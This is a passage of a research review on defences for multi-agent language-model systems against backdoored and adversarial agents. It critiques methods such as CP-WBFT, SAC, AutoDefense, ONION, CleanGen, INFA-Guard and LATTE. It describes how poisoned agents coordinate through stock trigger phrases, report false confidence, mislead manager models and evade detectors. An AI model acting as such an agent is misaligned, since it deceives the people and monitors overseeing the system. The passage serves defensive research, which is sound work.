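The "malicious" agents in these experiments were weaker language models. In the version where agents report their confidence, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the six malicious ones on the older GPT-3.5-turbo. In the other version, the models were LLaMA3.1-8B and LLaMA3-8B, respectively. The published prompts contain an instruction to answer the question but none to mislead anyone. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, which they picked because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one didn't.

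The internal-state version chose the right answer every time on both school mathematics and a safety task. Before the agents communicated, their average accuracy was 14.29%, or one in seven, in every layout. This would happen if the strong agent was right on all ten questions and the six weak agents were always wrong. In that case, the method only had to find the strong agent, a task that suits a classifier trained to recognise correct answers.

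The version that asks for confidence chose the right answer on 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions. But in the fully connected group, average accuracy was already 70% at the start, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. On the safety task, this version was right only 20% to 40% of the time.

These results don't contradict the classical limits, which cover agents that may do anything. A weak model makes mistakes, but it doesn't coordinate with others or lie about its confidence. Six real attackers could all argue for B exactly as honest agents would. A defender who saw only the messages couldn't distinguish this from a group where six honest agents were right and one poisoned agent defended A. To tell them apart, the defender would have to check the answer independently, for example by redoing the calculation.

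### What happens when an attacker lies about its confidence

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) object that CP-WBFT relies on attackers reporting their confidence honestly. They distinguish faulty agents, which follow the procedure but make mistakes, from adversarial ones, which don't follow it. Their main tests use four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary that repeats weak answers and always reports a confidence of 1.0.

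In a fully connected group answering common-sense questions, CP-WBFT reduced the average accuracy of all seven agents from 69.0% to 14.3%. The next table shows the strong agents' results in four tests, including results for Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). The last three tests have only about 30 questions each.

| Questions | Strong model | Adversaries | CP-WBFT, before and after | SAC, before and after |
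|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT-25) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The scoring rule explains most of this damage. If four strong agents agree on an answer with an average confidence of 0.95, one dishonest agent that reports 1.0 still outscores them. A stronger model doesn't help unless it also reports a confidence of 1.0. CP-WBFT had appeared to tolerate six malicious agents out of seven, but in these tests a single dishonest agent caused serious harm.

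The objection applies most directly to the version that asks agents for their confidence. If the defender runs every model and reads the internal states itself, an agent can't simply announce a score of 1.0. Zheng and colleagues got their perfect results this way, and Lee and colleagues' attack doesn't show that this version would fail. It still needs testing against agents that are trying to deceive, because a weaker model's mistakes don't show how the classifier would respond to a deliberately poisoned model.

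SAC ignores the confidence that other agents report. Each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of those that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. F is an upper limit on the number of faulty or adversarial neighbours. Unlike top-k isolation, SAC doesn't have to discard any answers, and an agent keeps them all if none scores lower than its own.

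The defender still has to supply F. If F is too low, some poisoned answers may remain, and if it is too high, an agent may discard good ones. A higher F also requires more links between agents, so that information can still spread after each agent has ignored F neighbours. With seven agents, even a fully connected network supports an F of at most three.

Lee and colleagues set F to three in their tests with seven and nine agents, and each test has three weak or adversarial agents in total. The results therefore show how SAC performs when F is correct, but not when it is wrong. The attack also favours SAC because it relies on false confidence scores, which SAC doesn't use. A harder test would use an adversary that writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, since SAC depends on each agent's ability to judge what it reads. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could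 discard its neighbours' correct answers and stay wrong.

With seven agents and six rounds, SAC also needs 91 language model calls for each question, compared with seven if each agent answered once.

### When agents join or leave

Limits such as "fewer than one third" rely on the group staying the same size. Seven agents can reach Byzantine agreement with two poisoned members, but if one clean agent crashes, the remaining six can tolerate only one, so the guarantee no longer holds even though the attacker has done nothing new.

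An attacker who can add agents can get round a limit even more easily. Suppose two of seven agents are poisoned, so the clean agents win a vote five to two. Three more poisoned agents would tie the vote, and a fourth would win it. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants. Starting another agent may take only another call to the same model, so a rule based on the share of poisoned agents offers little protection unless someone controls who can join.

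A defence can also change the group by mistakenly isolating clean agents. If it isolates two clean agents from a group of seven with two poisoned members, five agents remain. The clean agents still have a majority of three to two, but a group of five can reach Byzantine agreement only if at most one member is poisoned.

Lee and colleagues assume a fixed network and leave changing networks for later work. Whenever an agent joins or leaves, the defender can easily check the size of the group and recalculate the limit. But the number of poisoned agents is not easy to check, and an estimate made for the original group may be wrong as soon as its membership changes.

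## What does an external judge or reference model bring in?

A defender who can't rely on the agents' votes may use a model outside the group, which can do three jobs in an experiment. A blocking judge is part of the defence and decides whether to let a message or an answer through. A reference model is also part of the defence, but it only supplies a standard of normal text, usually as probabilities. The defender compares a suspect message or model with this standard. A scoring judge is part of the researcher's evaluation. It decides after the run whether the attack succeeded, so it affects the reported figure but not what the system did.

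Using the same model to block harmful answers and to score the defence can hide failures. Suppose a judge recognises 90 of 100 harmful answers and the defence blocks those 90. If the same judge then scores the other ten, it will probably label most of them harmless again, and the measured attack success rate will be near 0% instead of 10%.

### Checking a response before release

*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses several language-model agents as a judge to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model give harmful content it would normally refuse. The system holds back the protected model's response and places it in a template with OpenAI's content policy. One agent analyses the intention behind the response, a second infers what request could have produced it, and a third uses both to give a verdict. If the verdict is "invalid", the user gets a fixed refusal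 instead. None of the agents receives the user's original prompt, because wording that tricked the protected model might trick them too.

In the main test, jailbreaks succeeded against an undefended GPT-3.5 55.74% of the time. Three agents running on LLaMA-2-13b reduced the rate to 7.95%, and a single agent that followed all the steps reduced it to 9.44%, so most of the improvement comes from the steps rather than the extra agents. The choice of judge model mattered much more than the number of agents, as these results for the three-agent version show.

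| Judge model | Attack success rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b | 3.13% | 37.32% | 72.27% |
| LLaMA-2-13b | 7.95% | 6.76% | 92.91% |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 6.05% | 13.12% | 88.86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.95% | 0.96% | 95.40% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 12.77% | 0.44% | 96.10% |
| Vicuna-33b | 23.59% | 1.64% | 92.20% |

Mixtral has the highest accuracy but lets through four times as many attacks as LLaMA-2-7b. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test in which about 28% of the responses were harmful, so accuracy depends mostly on leaving harmless responses alone. Adding Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, as a fourth agent cut the LLaMA-2-7b version's false positive rate from 37.32% to 6.80% but raised its attack success rate from 3.13% to 11.08%.

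AutoDefense relies on the judge model to recognise harm and on the policy to define it. It also assumes that the attacker can change the prompt but can't directly change the response. That is reasonable for a jailbreak but not for a poisoned agent, whose responses the attacker controls. In the eight-agent example, a polite message in favour of answer B doesn't break any content policy, so a judge that applied the policy correctly would let it through. To stop the message, the judge would have to assess whether B is the right answer, not just whether the message breaks the policy.

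### Comparing text with a normal standard

ONION, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a reference model to clean a text before the suspect model reads it. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Fluent text has a low perplexity, and a stray word raises it. *ONION* deletes each word in turn and measures the change. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) gives the suspicion score of word i as

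fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ its perplexity without that word. To take an invented case, suppose "The film was cf wonderful" has a perplexity of 400, which drops to 80 without "cf" and to 390 without "wonderful". The scores are 320 and 10, so the defender deletes "cf".

The reference model can be small. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) ran ONION with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The defender relies on that model to measure fluency and assumes that the trigger is a word that doesn't fit, though an unusual surname or technical term may not fit either. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports that ONION works against inserted words but performs poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure, because perplexity no longer reveals it.

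ONION also has trouble with triggers made of ordinary phrases. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, poisoned agents recognise one another by stock phrases about having checked an answer. ONION altered 77% of the poisoned agents' messages but also 62% of the clean agents' messages, and it left 65% of the stock phrases intact. A defender who knew the phrases could have deleted them by exact matching.

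*CleanGen* (2024) applies a reference model to what the suspect model writes. The suspect model proposes a few tokens, and for each one the defence computes

s = probability under the suspect model ÷ probability under the reference model

If s reaches a chosen threshold, CleanGen discards the token and everything proposed after it, substitutes the reference model's token, and has the suspect model continue from there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 20 and a backdoored model gives the attacker's next word a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 90, so CleanGen replaces the word. An ordinary word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 has a ratio of 2, so CleanGen keeps it.

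The ratio measures disagreement, which can have causes other than a backdoor. If a medical model gives the correct drug name a probability of 0.8 and a general reference model gives it 0.02, the ratio is 40 and CleanGen replaces a correct word. The design carries this risk because the reference is the less capable model. CleanGen also relies on the assumption that the reference does not have the same backdoor. Two models fine-tuned from one poisoned download could both give the attacker's word a probability of 0.9, so the ratio would be 1 and CleanGen would keep the word. The defender also needs token probabilities from both models, which not every commercial service provides.

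### Better answers without better detection

A weak reference model can make a good answer worse. A strong judge can also correct a bad answer without detecting any poisoning. INFA-Guard, the defence that treats persuaded agents separately from the original attackers, uses a language model to rewrite the persuaded agents' replies. Zhou and colleagues instruct that model to remove malicious content, but also to "Give the correct answer". The rewriting model is GPT-4o, while in half of the main tests the agents run on the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

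The eight-agent vote shows how much such an instruction could contribute. Suppose the three poisoned agents have persuaded two clean ones, so B leads by five votes to three. A useless detector picks three of the eight agents at random. If the defence isolates those three, A wins the remaining vote only when all three had voted for B, which happens 18% of the time. If a judge that always answers correctly rewrites their replies instead, A wins whenever at least two of the three had voted for B, which happens 71% of the time, and another 27% of votes end in a tie. The detector is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the judge's ability to answer the question.

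Zhou and colleagues sensibly used GPT-4o as the outside model in every defence they compared that calls one. However, G-Safeguard doesn't call an outside model, so this didn't put it on equal terms with INFA-Guard. The researchers also report no test in which GPT-4o answers the questions alone. Some of INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard may therefore come from GPT-4o's answers.

Their results also show that a strong judge alone isn't enough. Inspector, another defence they compared, has GPT-4o review and correct the agents' messages. Against prompt attacks on common-sense questions, it reduced the attack success rate from 59.3% to 26.9% when the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79.3% to 76.3% when they ran on Qwen3-235B-A22B. INFA-Guard, using the same outside model, reduced the rate on Qwen3-235B-A22B to 13.4%, so its detection and its replacement of attackers probably account for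 much of the reduction.

Xiao and colleagues' 2026 comparison may contain an example of the opposite. Accuracy on exam questions rose from 0.72 to 0.85 with AutoDefense before the backdoors activated, though AutoDefense hardly ever isolated the right agents. But the undefended system scored 0.90 on one set of 20 questions, so the gain could also be due to an easier sample.

### Letting the judge work alone

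A simple control is to give the judge the same questions without the agents' messages. The judge's model version and settings should be the same, and the number of attempts should be similar. A second control keeps the agents but has the judge correct randomly chosen ones, which shows what detection adds. Every defence in the comparison should also use the same judge in the same way.

All the figures in this table are invented. Defence P detects suspicious agents and has a judge correct their answers. Defence Q only isolates the agents it suspects.

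| Condition (invented figures) | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with no defence | 78% | 55% |
| Judge alone | 90% | 90% |
| Defence P | 87% | 84% |
| Judge corrects random agents | 86% | 81% |
| Defence Q | 77% | 72% |
| Defence Q's detector, with the judge correcting | 87% | 86% |

P scores 12 points higher than Q under attack, but when both defences use the judge, Q is two points ahead. P's detector adds only three points to what the judge achieves by correcting agents at random. A table with only P, Q and the undefended system would leave out both of these comparisons. The judge does better alone than in any of the combinations, and the attack doesn't affect it because it never reads a poisoned message. Someone who only wants correct answers to these questions would do better to ask the judge alone.

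If the judge had scored 60% alone, P's 84% would be much better evidence for the defence, since the judge alone could not have supplied most of the correct answers. The control should also fit the task. For an agent that books travel, the judge should get the same request and tool descriptions and choose an action. For harmful content, the judge should answer the original request itself, and evaluators should count how often it refuses.

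### Versions, cost and private data

A commercial provider can change the model behind a name during a study, or withdraw it afterwards. The AutoDefense results suggest this could matter a lot, since the same instructions produced false positive rates from under 1% to 37% with different judges. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models and attacks have changed quickly since AutoDefense appeared, and points to calls for tests on newer ones. Researchers can at least record the exact version and date, keep every verdict, and regularly rerun a fixed set of labelled messages to check for changed verdicts. With an open-weight judge, they can also keep a copy of the model.

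The more often the judge runs, the more delay it adds and the more harmless messages it blocks. AutoDefense's three-agent version took an average of 6.95 seconds per response on one high-end graphics processor. Eight agents over three rounds write 24 responses, so checking them one after another would add almost three minutes to each question. With LLaMA-2-13b's false positive rate of 6.76%, the judge would block an average of 1.6 harmless messages per question, if that rate held for messages between agents.

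A defence can save money by consulting the judge only about agents it already suspects. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, INFA-Guard's outside model read 7.2% as much text as the agents did and wrote 9.3% as much. Inspector's read 227.1% as much and wrote 74.9% as much. A results table that leaves out these figures makes Inspector look like an ordinary alternative to G-Safeguard, which uses no outside model.

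An external judge receives whatever it checks. If agents discuss a patient's records, a judge accessed through another company's interface receives those records too, which may rule it out for a hospital. A judge on the hospital's own machines avoids this but may be weaker. If it is, results obtained with a large commercial judge are weak evidence of how well the defence would work with the judge the hospital could use.

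### Shared mistakes and hostile messages

A judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from the agents'. Suppose the agents and the judge are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 1%. If they run on the same model, or learned from much the same text, both could be wrong on close to 10%, and the judge would approve nearly every wrong answer. Adding more judges from the same model family doesn't help much. A poisoned model is an extreme case, because a judge built from the same download could have the same backdoor.

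The judge also has to read text that an attacker may have written. AutoDefense reduces the risk by withholding the user's prompt, but a poisoned agent can still address the judge in its response. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) tested a related weakness in systems where a manager model summarises the responses of ten agents. Two of the agents were malicious and wrote responses meant to mislead the manager. On news tasks, they made the final answer wrong 61% of the time and produced the attacker's chosen answer 49% of the time, without knowing the other agents' responses, how the manager combined them, or which model it ran on. A blocking judge has a narrower job than this manager and might resist better, but showing that would require a test in which someone tries to influence the judge.

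### How reliable is a scoring judge?

The difficulty of scoring depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues use mostly questions with fixed answers, and their attacker always wants the same fixed response, so a simple program can compare the output with both. Zhou and colleagues need a scoring judge only for memory attacks. GPT-4o-mini receives an agent's answer and the correct one, and returns 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. Comparing two answers is easier than answering the question, and it leaves little room for the answer GPT-4o-mini would have given to affect the score. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how often its scores agreed with people's.

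Wang, Chen and Gong rely on models much more heavily. They wanted 500 tasks with reference answers in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, but the tasks in the existing benchmark were open-ended and had none. So they used GPT-5.6-Sol to write new tasks with answers and Claude Opus 5 to check the answers, and discarded any task that failed the check. GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote the attacker's false answers, ran some of the agents, generated and refined the malicious responses, and judged whether each attack had succeeded.

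The check by a second company's model is a safeguard, but it covers only the reference answers. If GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 make the same mistake, the reference will be wrong, and a correct answer from the agent may count as a successful attack. Separately, GPT-5.6-Sol both scores the attacks and gives feedback that Wang, Chen and Gong's own attack uses to improve its responses, so that attack could learn to exploit the model's scoring errors. The rival attacks get no such feedback, which could exaggerate the difference between them and the paper's own attack.

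They add a second measure that doesn't need a judge, based on the similarity of embeddings. For an attack with a chosen answer, it is

attack success value = average of (1 + cosine similarity to the attacker's answer) ÷ 2

An answer with a cosine similarity of 0 to the attacker's already scores 0.5, so the score can't be read as the percentage of attacks that succeed. The measure also isn't independent of the proposed defence, SecMAS, because both use the same embedding model. SecMAS selects the response whose embedding is closest to those of enough other agents. If changing a number or dropping a "not" barely changes the embedding, SecMAS may accept the false response and the measure may miss it. GPT-5.6-Sol's verdicts are better evidence in such cases.

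Scoring errors matter most when a defence works well. If p is the true attack success rate, h the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and e the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, then

measured rate = h × p + e × (1 − p)

With a hypothetical judge that has h = 0.90 and e = 0.05, a true rate of 50% is measured as 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true rate of 5% is measured as 9.25%, and more than half of the reported successes are mistakes.

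There is little evidence in this work on how often such judges agree with people or exact answers. AutoDefense's accuracy figures compare verdicts with known labels, but they date from 2024 and concern harmful content. The closest equivalent from 2026 is Xiao and colleagues' check of AutoDefense against the true list of poisoned agents. It did badly, mostly because a content policy isn't designed to catch wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how well a newer model would score answers against a reference.

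A judge's overall agreement with human labels can be misleading too. If 5% of attacks succeed, a judge that marks every attack as a failure agrees with those labels 95% of the time. A random sample of 100 runs would contain only about five successes, too few to estimate h. Two separate human-labelled samples are more informative, one of runs the judge marked as successes and one of runs it marked as failures. Each defence should have its own pair of samples, because the judge may make different mistakes on the refusals AutoDefense leaves than on the rewritten answers INFA-Guard leaves.

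## What happens when defences with different priors share one results table?

In August 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested five defences against the same attack. The poisoned agents work normally until they see messages from enough other poisoned agents, then all give the same wrong answer. The researchers published a table of the defences' priors alongside the results, so readers can check how much of each score might come from the prior rather than the method.

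As in the eight-agent example, the agents discuss each question for three rounds, read all of one another's messages and then vote. The questions come from CSQA, MMLU, GSM8K, two school-science sets (ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, or OBQA) and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of reasoning. With three poisoned agents, the attack stays dormant and the undefended system's average accuracy is 0.80. A fourth poisoned agent activates the attack, and accuracy falls to almost zero on all six sets.

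### How LATTE works

LATTE, Xiao and colleagues' own defence, learns how a model's internal state normally changes from one round to the next and flags unusual changes. Just before an agent writes its response, LATTE reads the numbers the model has computed at five of its layers. It subtracts the previous round's numbers, rescales the differences and joins them into one list, v.

From 100 clean dialogues per question set, it finds the few directions in which v usually varies, eight in the standard configuration. The agent's score is

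score = length of the part of v outside those directions ÷ length of v

so 0 is a completely normal change and 1 is a change with nothing in common with the clean ones. After one score above the threshold, LATTE withholds the agent's response from the others but lets the agent keep its vote. A normal score in the next round lifts this quarantine, while a second high score removes the agent from both the discussion and the vote.

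LATTE relies heavily on scoring changes in an agent's internal state. When Xiao and colleagues scored the state itself, the same detector isolated every honest agent on two of the three question sets they tried. LATTE also rarely isolates agents permanently just for disagreeing. In clean runs, agents held a minority view 254 times, and LATTE permanently isolated one of them.

LATTE's threshold is the 99.9% quantile of the clean scores, so about 0.1% of later clean responses should exceed it. In clean test runs, however, LATTE quarantined 4.4% of correct responses, ranging from 0.1% on MMLU to 8.8% on OBQA. One possible reason is that the same 100 dialogues supply both the normal directions and the threshold, which would make new dialogues look slightly less normal. Accuracy in clean runs was the same with and without LATTE on all six sets, and quarantined agents could still vote.

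### What each defence had to work with

The published table of priors has three columns for resources and two for when the defence acts. This version adds the details that Xiao and colleagues give elsewhere.

| Defence | Clean data or model | Attack labels or attacker count | Outside model | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Yes | Yes: labels that reveal the attacker's answer | Yes | During the run |
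| BlindGuard | Yes | Yes: the exact attacker count | Yes | During the run |
| AutoDefense | No | No | Yes: GPT-4o-mini as judge | Afterwards |
| ONION | Yes | No | Yes: a reference language model | During the run |
| LATTE | Yes | No | No | During the run |

This table declares more than most comparisons do. Hu and colleagues describe BlindGuard as requiring only normal interaction data, whereas this table also lists the attacker count. But a yes can mean very different things. In the "outside model" column, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard presumably have a yes for the small text encoder that turns messages into embeddings, while AutoDefense has one for a commercial language model. ONION has a yes for clean data or a clean model although it used no clean dialogues, apparently because of its reference model, which has its own column.

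The clean data also differed. LATTE's dialogues came from the same tasks and communication set-up as the test, while BlindGuard learned from conversations in an external set-up, not from the system it had to protect.

The table's largest omission is a column for access to the model's internal states, which only LATTE uses. Xiao and colleagues state this requirement elsewhere. LATTE is the only one of the five defences that can't run on a closed commercial model, but someone who read only the table would conclude that it needs less than any of the others except AutoDefense.

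### Accuracy while the attack is active

All the scores below are for four poisoned agents. Xiao and colleagues report LATTE's average, and the other averages follow from their figures.

| Defence | CSQA | MMLU | GSM8K | ARC | OBQA | StrategyQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ONION | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
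| AutoDefense | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| BlindGuard | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| LATTE | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

LATTE had the highest score on every set except GSM8K. Attack labels and the true attacker count should both help a defence, but the two defences that had them still scored lower than LATTE on average, so those priors can't explain its lead. The comparison doesn't establish whether LATTE is the better method, because LATTE had advantages of its own.

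### Which way each prior pushes

G-Safeguard's labels helped mainly once the attack was active. Xiao and colleagues use an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, to measure how well each defence identifies the poisoned agents. G-Safeguard's average F1 was 0.25 while the attack was dormant and 0.83 once it was active. The labelled training data contained the attacker's answer, and the detector seems to have learned to recognise it. Poisoned agents don't give that answer until they activate, so the labels gave the detector little useful information before then.

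Miao and colleagues use G-Safeguard as an upper bound, which makes sense only if the labelled examples resemble the attack in the test and the defences being compared read the same messages. Here the labels came from other conversations, and LATTE had a source of evidence that G-Safeguard lacked.

BlindGuard's result depends much more on its prior. When four of the eight agents are poisoned, it isolates four, so random choice would give an average F1 of 0.50, and BlindGuard scored 0.48. With three poisoned agents, it scored 0.74, about twice the random score of 0.375. This is probably because BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the group, and a group split four against four has no majority.

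BlindGuard brought accuracy back to 0.65, perhaps mostly because it was given the attacker count and so isolated four agents in every run, regardless of its scores. The attack needs all four poisoned agents, so isolating any one of them after the first round keeps the other three dormant. Four agents picked at random from eight include at least one poisoned agent 69 times out of 70.

A second experiment supports this explanation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents choose tools, BlindGuard flagged 68% of the clean agents and only 33% of the poisoned ones. Yet it cut the poisoned agents' use of the attacker's tool from 34% to 3%, the lowest rate of any defence tested. LATTE flagged 8% of clean agents and 53% of poisoned ones, but lowered the rate only to 25%. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that isolates four agents at random, which would show how much BlindGuard's detector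 added.

AutoDefense's prior lowered its score. Its judge normally checks a response before release, but Xiao and colleagues gave it the messages from finished, undefended conversations and then removed the agents it had flagged. By then the attack had activated and the clean agents had read the wrong answers, so AutoDefense could not have stopped the spread.

AutoDefense's low score is due partly to timing and partly to its failure to identify the right agents. In a separate test of 20 GSM8K questions with the attack active, 14 votes ended in a tie, which suggests that the clean agents mostly kept to their answers. Removing a single poisoned agent afterwards would have broken those ties. AutoDefense reached only 0.30 on GSM8K because it rarely identified the right agents, with an average F1 of 0.13 across the six sets. Its overall score of 0.11 is fair evidence that this judge and policy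 don't suit the attack, but weak evidence about a judge that checks messages before release.

ONION had a different disadvantage because it edits messages and never removes an agent, so all four poisoned agents keep their votes. Once the poisoned agents activate, the clean agents can at best tie the vote.

LATTE's clean data and internal access both raised its score. The dialogues came from the same clean model that the honest agents ran on, which is about as close a match as a defender could get. A defender with such a model could simply run all eight agents on it. LATTE makes more sense where outside suppliers provide some of the models and the defender runs them on its own machines.

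LATTE's results depended on the source of its clean dialogues. The main results use dialogues based on training questions. When Xiao and colleagues used dialogues based on test questions instead, the share of poisoned agents that LATTE permanently isolated fell from 100% to 83% with the attack active, and from 100% to 58% with it dormant. Average accuracy under attack fell from 0.79 to 0.73, a drop nearly as large as LATTE's lead over G-Safeguard.

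Internal access alone doesn't guarantee a good result, however, because the choice of what to measure also matters. The version that scored the internal state instead of its changes had the same access, but its accuracy under attack averaged 0.24 on three sets, compared with 0.75 for LATTE.

### Did every defence answer the same questions?

Some scores for the dormant attack are oddly high. The MMLU score rose with AutoDefense, and it rose more with G-Safeguard, from 0.72 without a defence to 0.88. Isolating agents might improve accuracy a little by removing weak answers, but a gain of 0.16 is hard to explain when all the agents are working normally.

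The defences may have answered different numbers of questions. Xiao and colleagues state that the question-answering tests use 100 questions per set, but all six of AutoDefense's scores under attack are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if it had answered only 20. Two of those scores are zero, which is possible with any number of questions. With 100 questions, the chance that the other four would all be multiples of 0.05 is roughly 1 in 600.

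Smaller tests in the same paper suggest the same thing. On samples of 20 questions, the undefended system with a dormant attack averaged 0.86 across the six sets, and G-Safeguard averaged 0.84. Compared with the 100-question baseline of 0.80, G-Safeguard appears to improve a system that isn't under active attack. The slight drop from the 20-question baseline is more plausible. This is an inference from the published scores, and Xiao and colleagues don't say that any defence in the main table used a smaller sample.

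A smaller, easier sample would have made G-Safeguard and AutoDefense look better, so it doesn't explain LATTE's lead either. But the smaller sample would make that lead less certain, because scores on 20 questions vary more by chance. LATTE is 0.065 ahead of G-Safeguard. If both answered 100 separate questions per set, a 95% range for the true difference would be about 0.02 to 0.11. If G-Safeguard answered only 20, the range would be about −0.02 to 0.15, which includes zero. Xiao and colleagues repeated LATTE's test on three retrained versions of the poisoned model and got similar results, but they report no such repeats for the other defences.

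### Does LATTE detect poisoning or just a different model?

In these tests, all the honest agents run on one model, and all the poisoned agents run on another that has had further training. A detector could therefore identify every poisoned agent just by telling the two models apart, without responding to anything harmful.

Xiao and colleagues tested the clean and the poisoned model on conversations with few or many of the signals that activate the attack. Each combination of model and signal level covered 160 changes of state on each of three question sets.

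| Model | Few signals | Many signals |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Poisoned | 100% flagged | 100% flagged |

LATTE separates the models perfectly, but the separation doesn't depend on the signals. It flagged the poisoned model just as often when nothing prompted the model to misbehave. This makes LATTE useful as an early warning and explains why it can stop the attack before it activates, but it also means that LATTE isn't detecting activation. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish the effects of activation from broader differences between the models.

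The distinction matters to anyone who updates models. Suppose a company fine-tunes one of its eight agents to write in a friendlier style. If LATTE responds to any unfamiliar training, it will isolate that agent. If the defender only needs to know that an agent's model has changed, comparing the model file with an approved copy is easier and more reliable than running LATTE.

A harmlessly fine-tuned control would help settle the question. The researcher would train the same clean model for as long as the poisoned one, on the same conversations but always with normal answers, and then put it in the poisoned model's place among the eight agents. If LATTE rarely flagged this control, its flags on the poisoned model would be much better evidence that it detects something specific to the backdoor. If it flagged the control nearly every time, the perfect separation would be little evidence that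 it detects poisoning.

The nearest test in the paper uses a clean model retrained from a different random seed. When LATTE was calibrated on the original clean model, it permanently isolated 2.3% of agents running on the retrained one, averaged over three question sets, compared with about 0.8% for the original. Adding dialogues from a third clean model to the calibration data reduced the retrained model's rate to 0.5%. LATTE therefore doesn't flag every model with different weights, as the crudest version of the objection would claim. But the retrained model learned from the same clean data in the same way, so it was about as similar to the original as a separately trained model could be. The test doesn't show how LATTE would treat a model fine-tuned for another harmless purpose.

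LATTE's results on other poisoned models are also mixed. Against a model poisoned by a simpler training method, it permanently isolated all the poisoned agents on MMLU, 65% on CSQA and only 31% on GSM8K. That model had also received extra training, so LATTE evidently doesn't flag extra training every time. But these misses also show that its near-perfect detection in the main comparison depends partly on which model was tested.

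Research on single models shows why the missing control is important. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared five kinds of backdoored model with the original, Qwen3.5-4B. For each, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. They took the idea from TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, whose clean models include some that were trained on data containing the trigger but did not learn to misbehave.

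Two apparent detections failed this check. One method searched the changes in the weights for tokens that the model had learned to recognise. For some backdoors, it ranked the trigger first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless control. The method had detected something from the training data, which doesn't show that it makes the model misbehave. In the other case, words associated with refusal had looked like a sign of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues also point to earlier findings that narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's internal activity even on unrelated text, so an unusual internal state needn't come from a backdoor.

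The clean models' training recipe can also matter. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that its weight-based detector flagged two of six clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the clean calibration models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. The paper also found that the raw token rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the unadjusted measurement detected was unrelated to a backdoor. Both papers show that a detector can respond strongly to ordinary fine-tuning, but neither tests LATTE, which measures changes during a conversation rather than in the weights.

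Xiao and colleagues tried one attack designed with LATTE in mind, but its poisoned agents never gave the attacker's answer, even with no defence. They treat this as a failed attack rather than evidence that LATTE is robust, and they don't claim that LATTE would withstand an adaptive attacker.

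## How do tuning and the choice of test attacks favour a defence?

A defence can benefit from knowledge of the test attack even if its stated priors include no attack labels or attacker count. That knowledge often enters through the method's settings, such as the score above which a detector flags an input. Developers can try several values against the test attack and keep the one that gives the lowest attack success rate. A defender can't do this, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a guide to common mistakes in security research, calls this problem "biased parameter selection".

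### A threshold picked on the test attack

Suppose a repair method gives every neuron a suspicion score and deletes the neurons that score above a threshold. A researcher tests it on two models, each with a different backdoor and a clean accuracy of 93% before the repair. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy, both models | Attack 1 success | Attack 2 success |
|---|---|---|---|
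| 0.8 | 92% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 91% | 4% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 3% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 2% | 4% |

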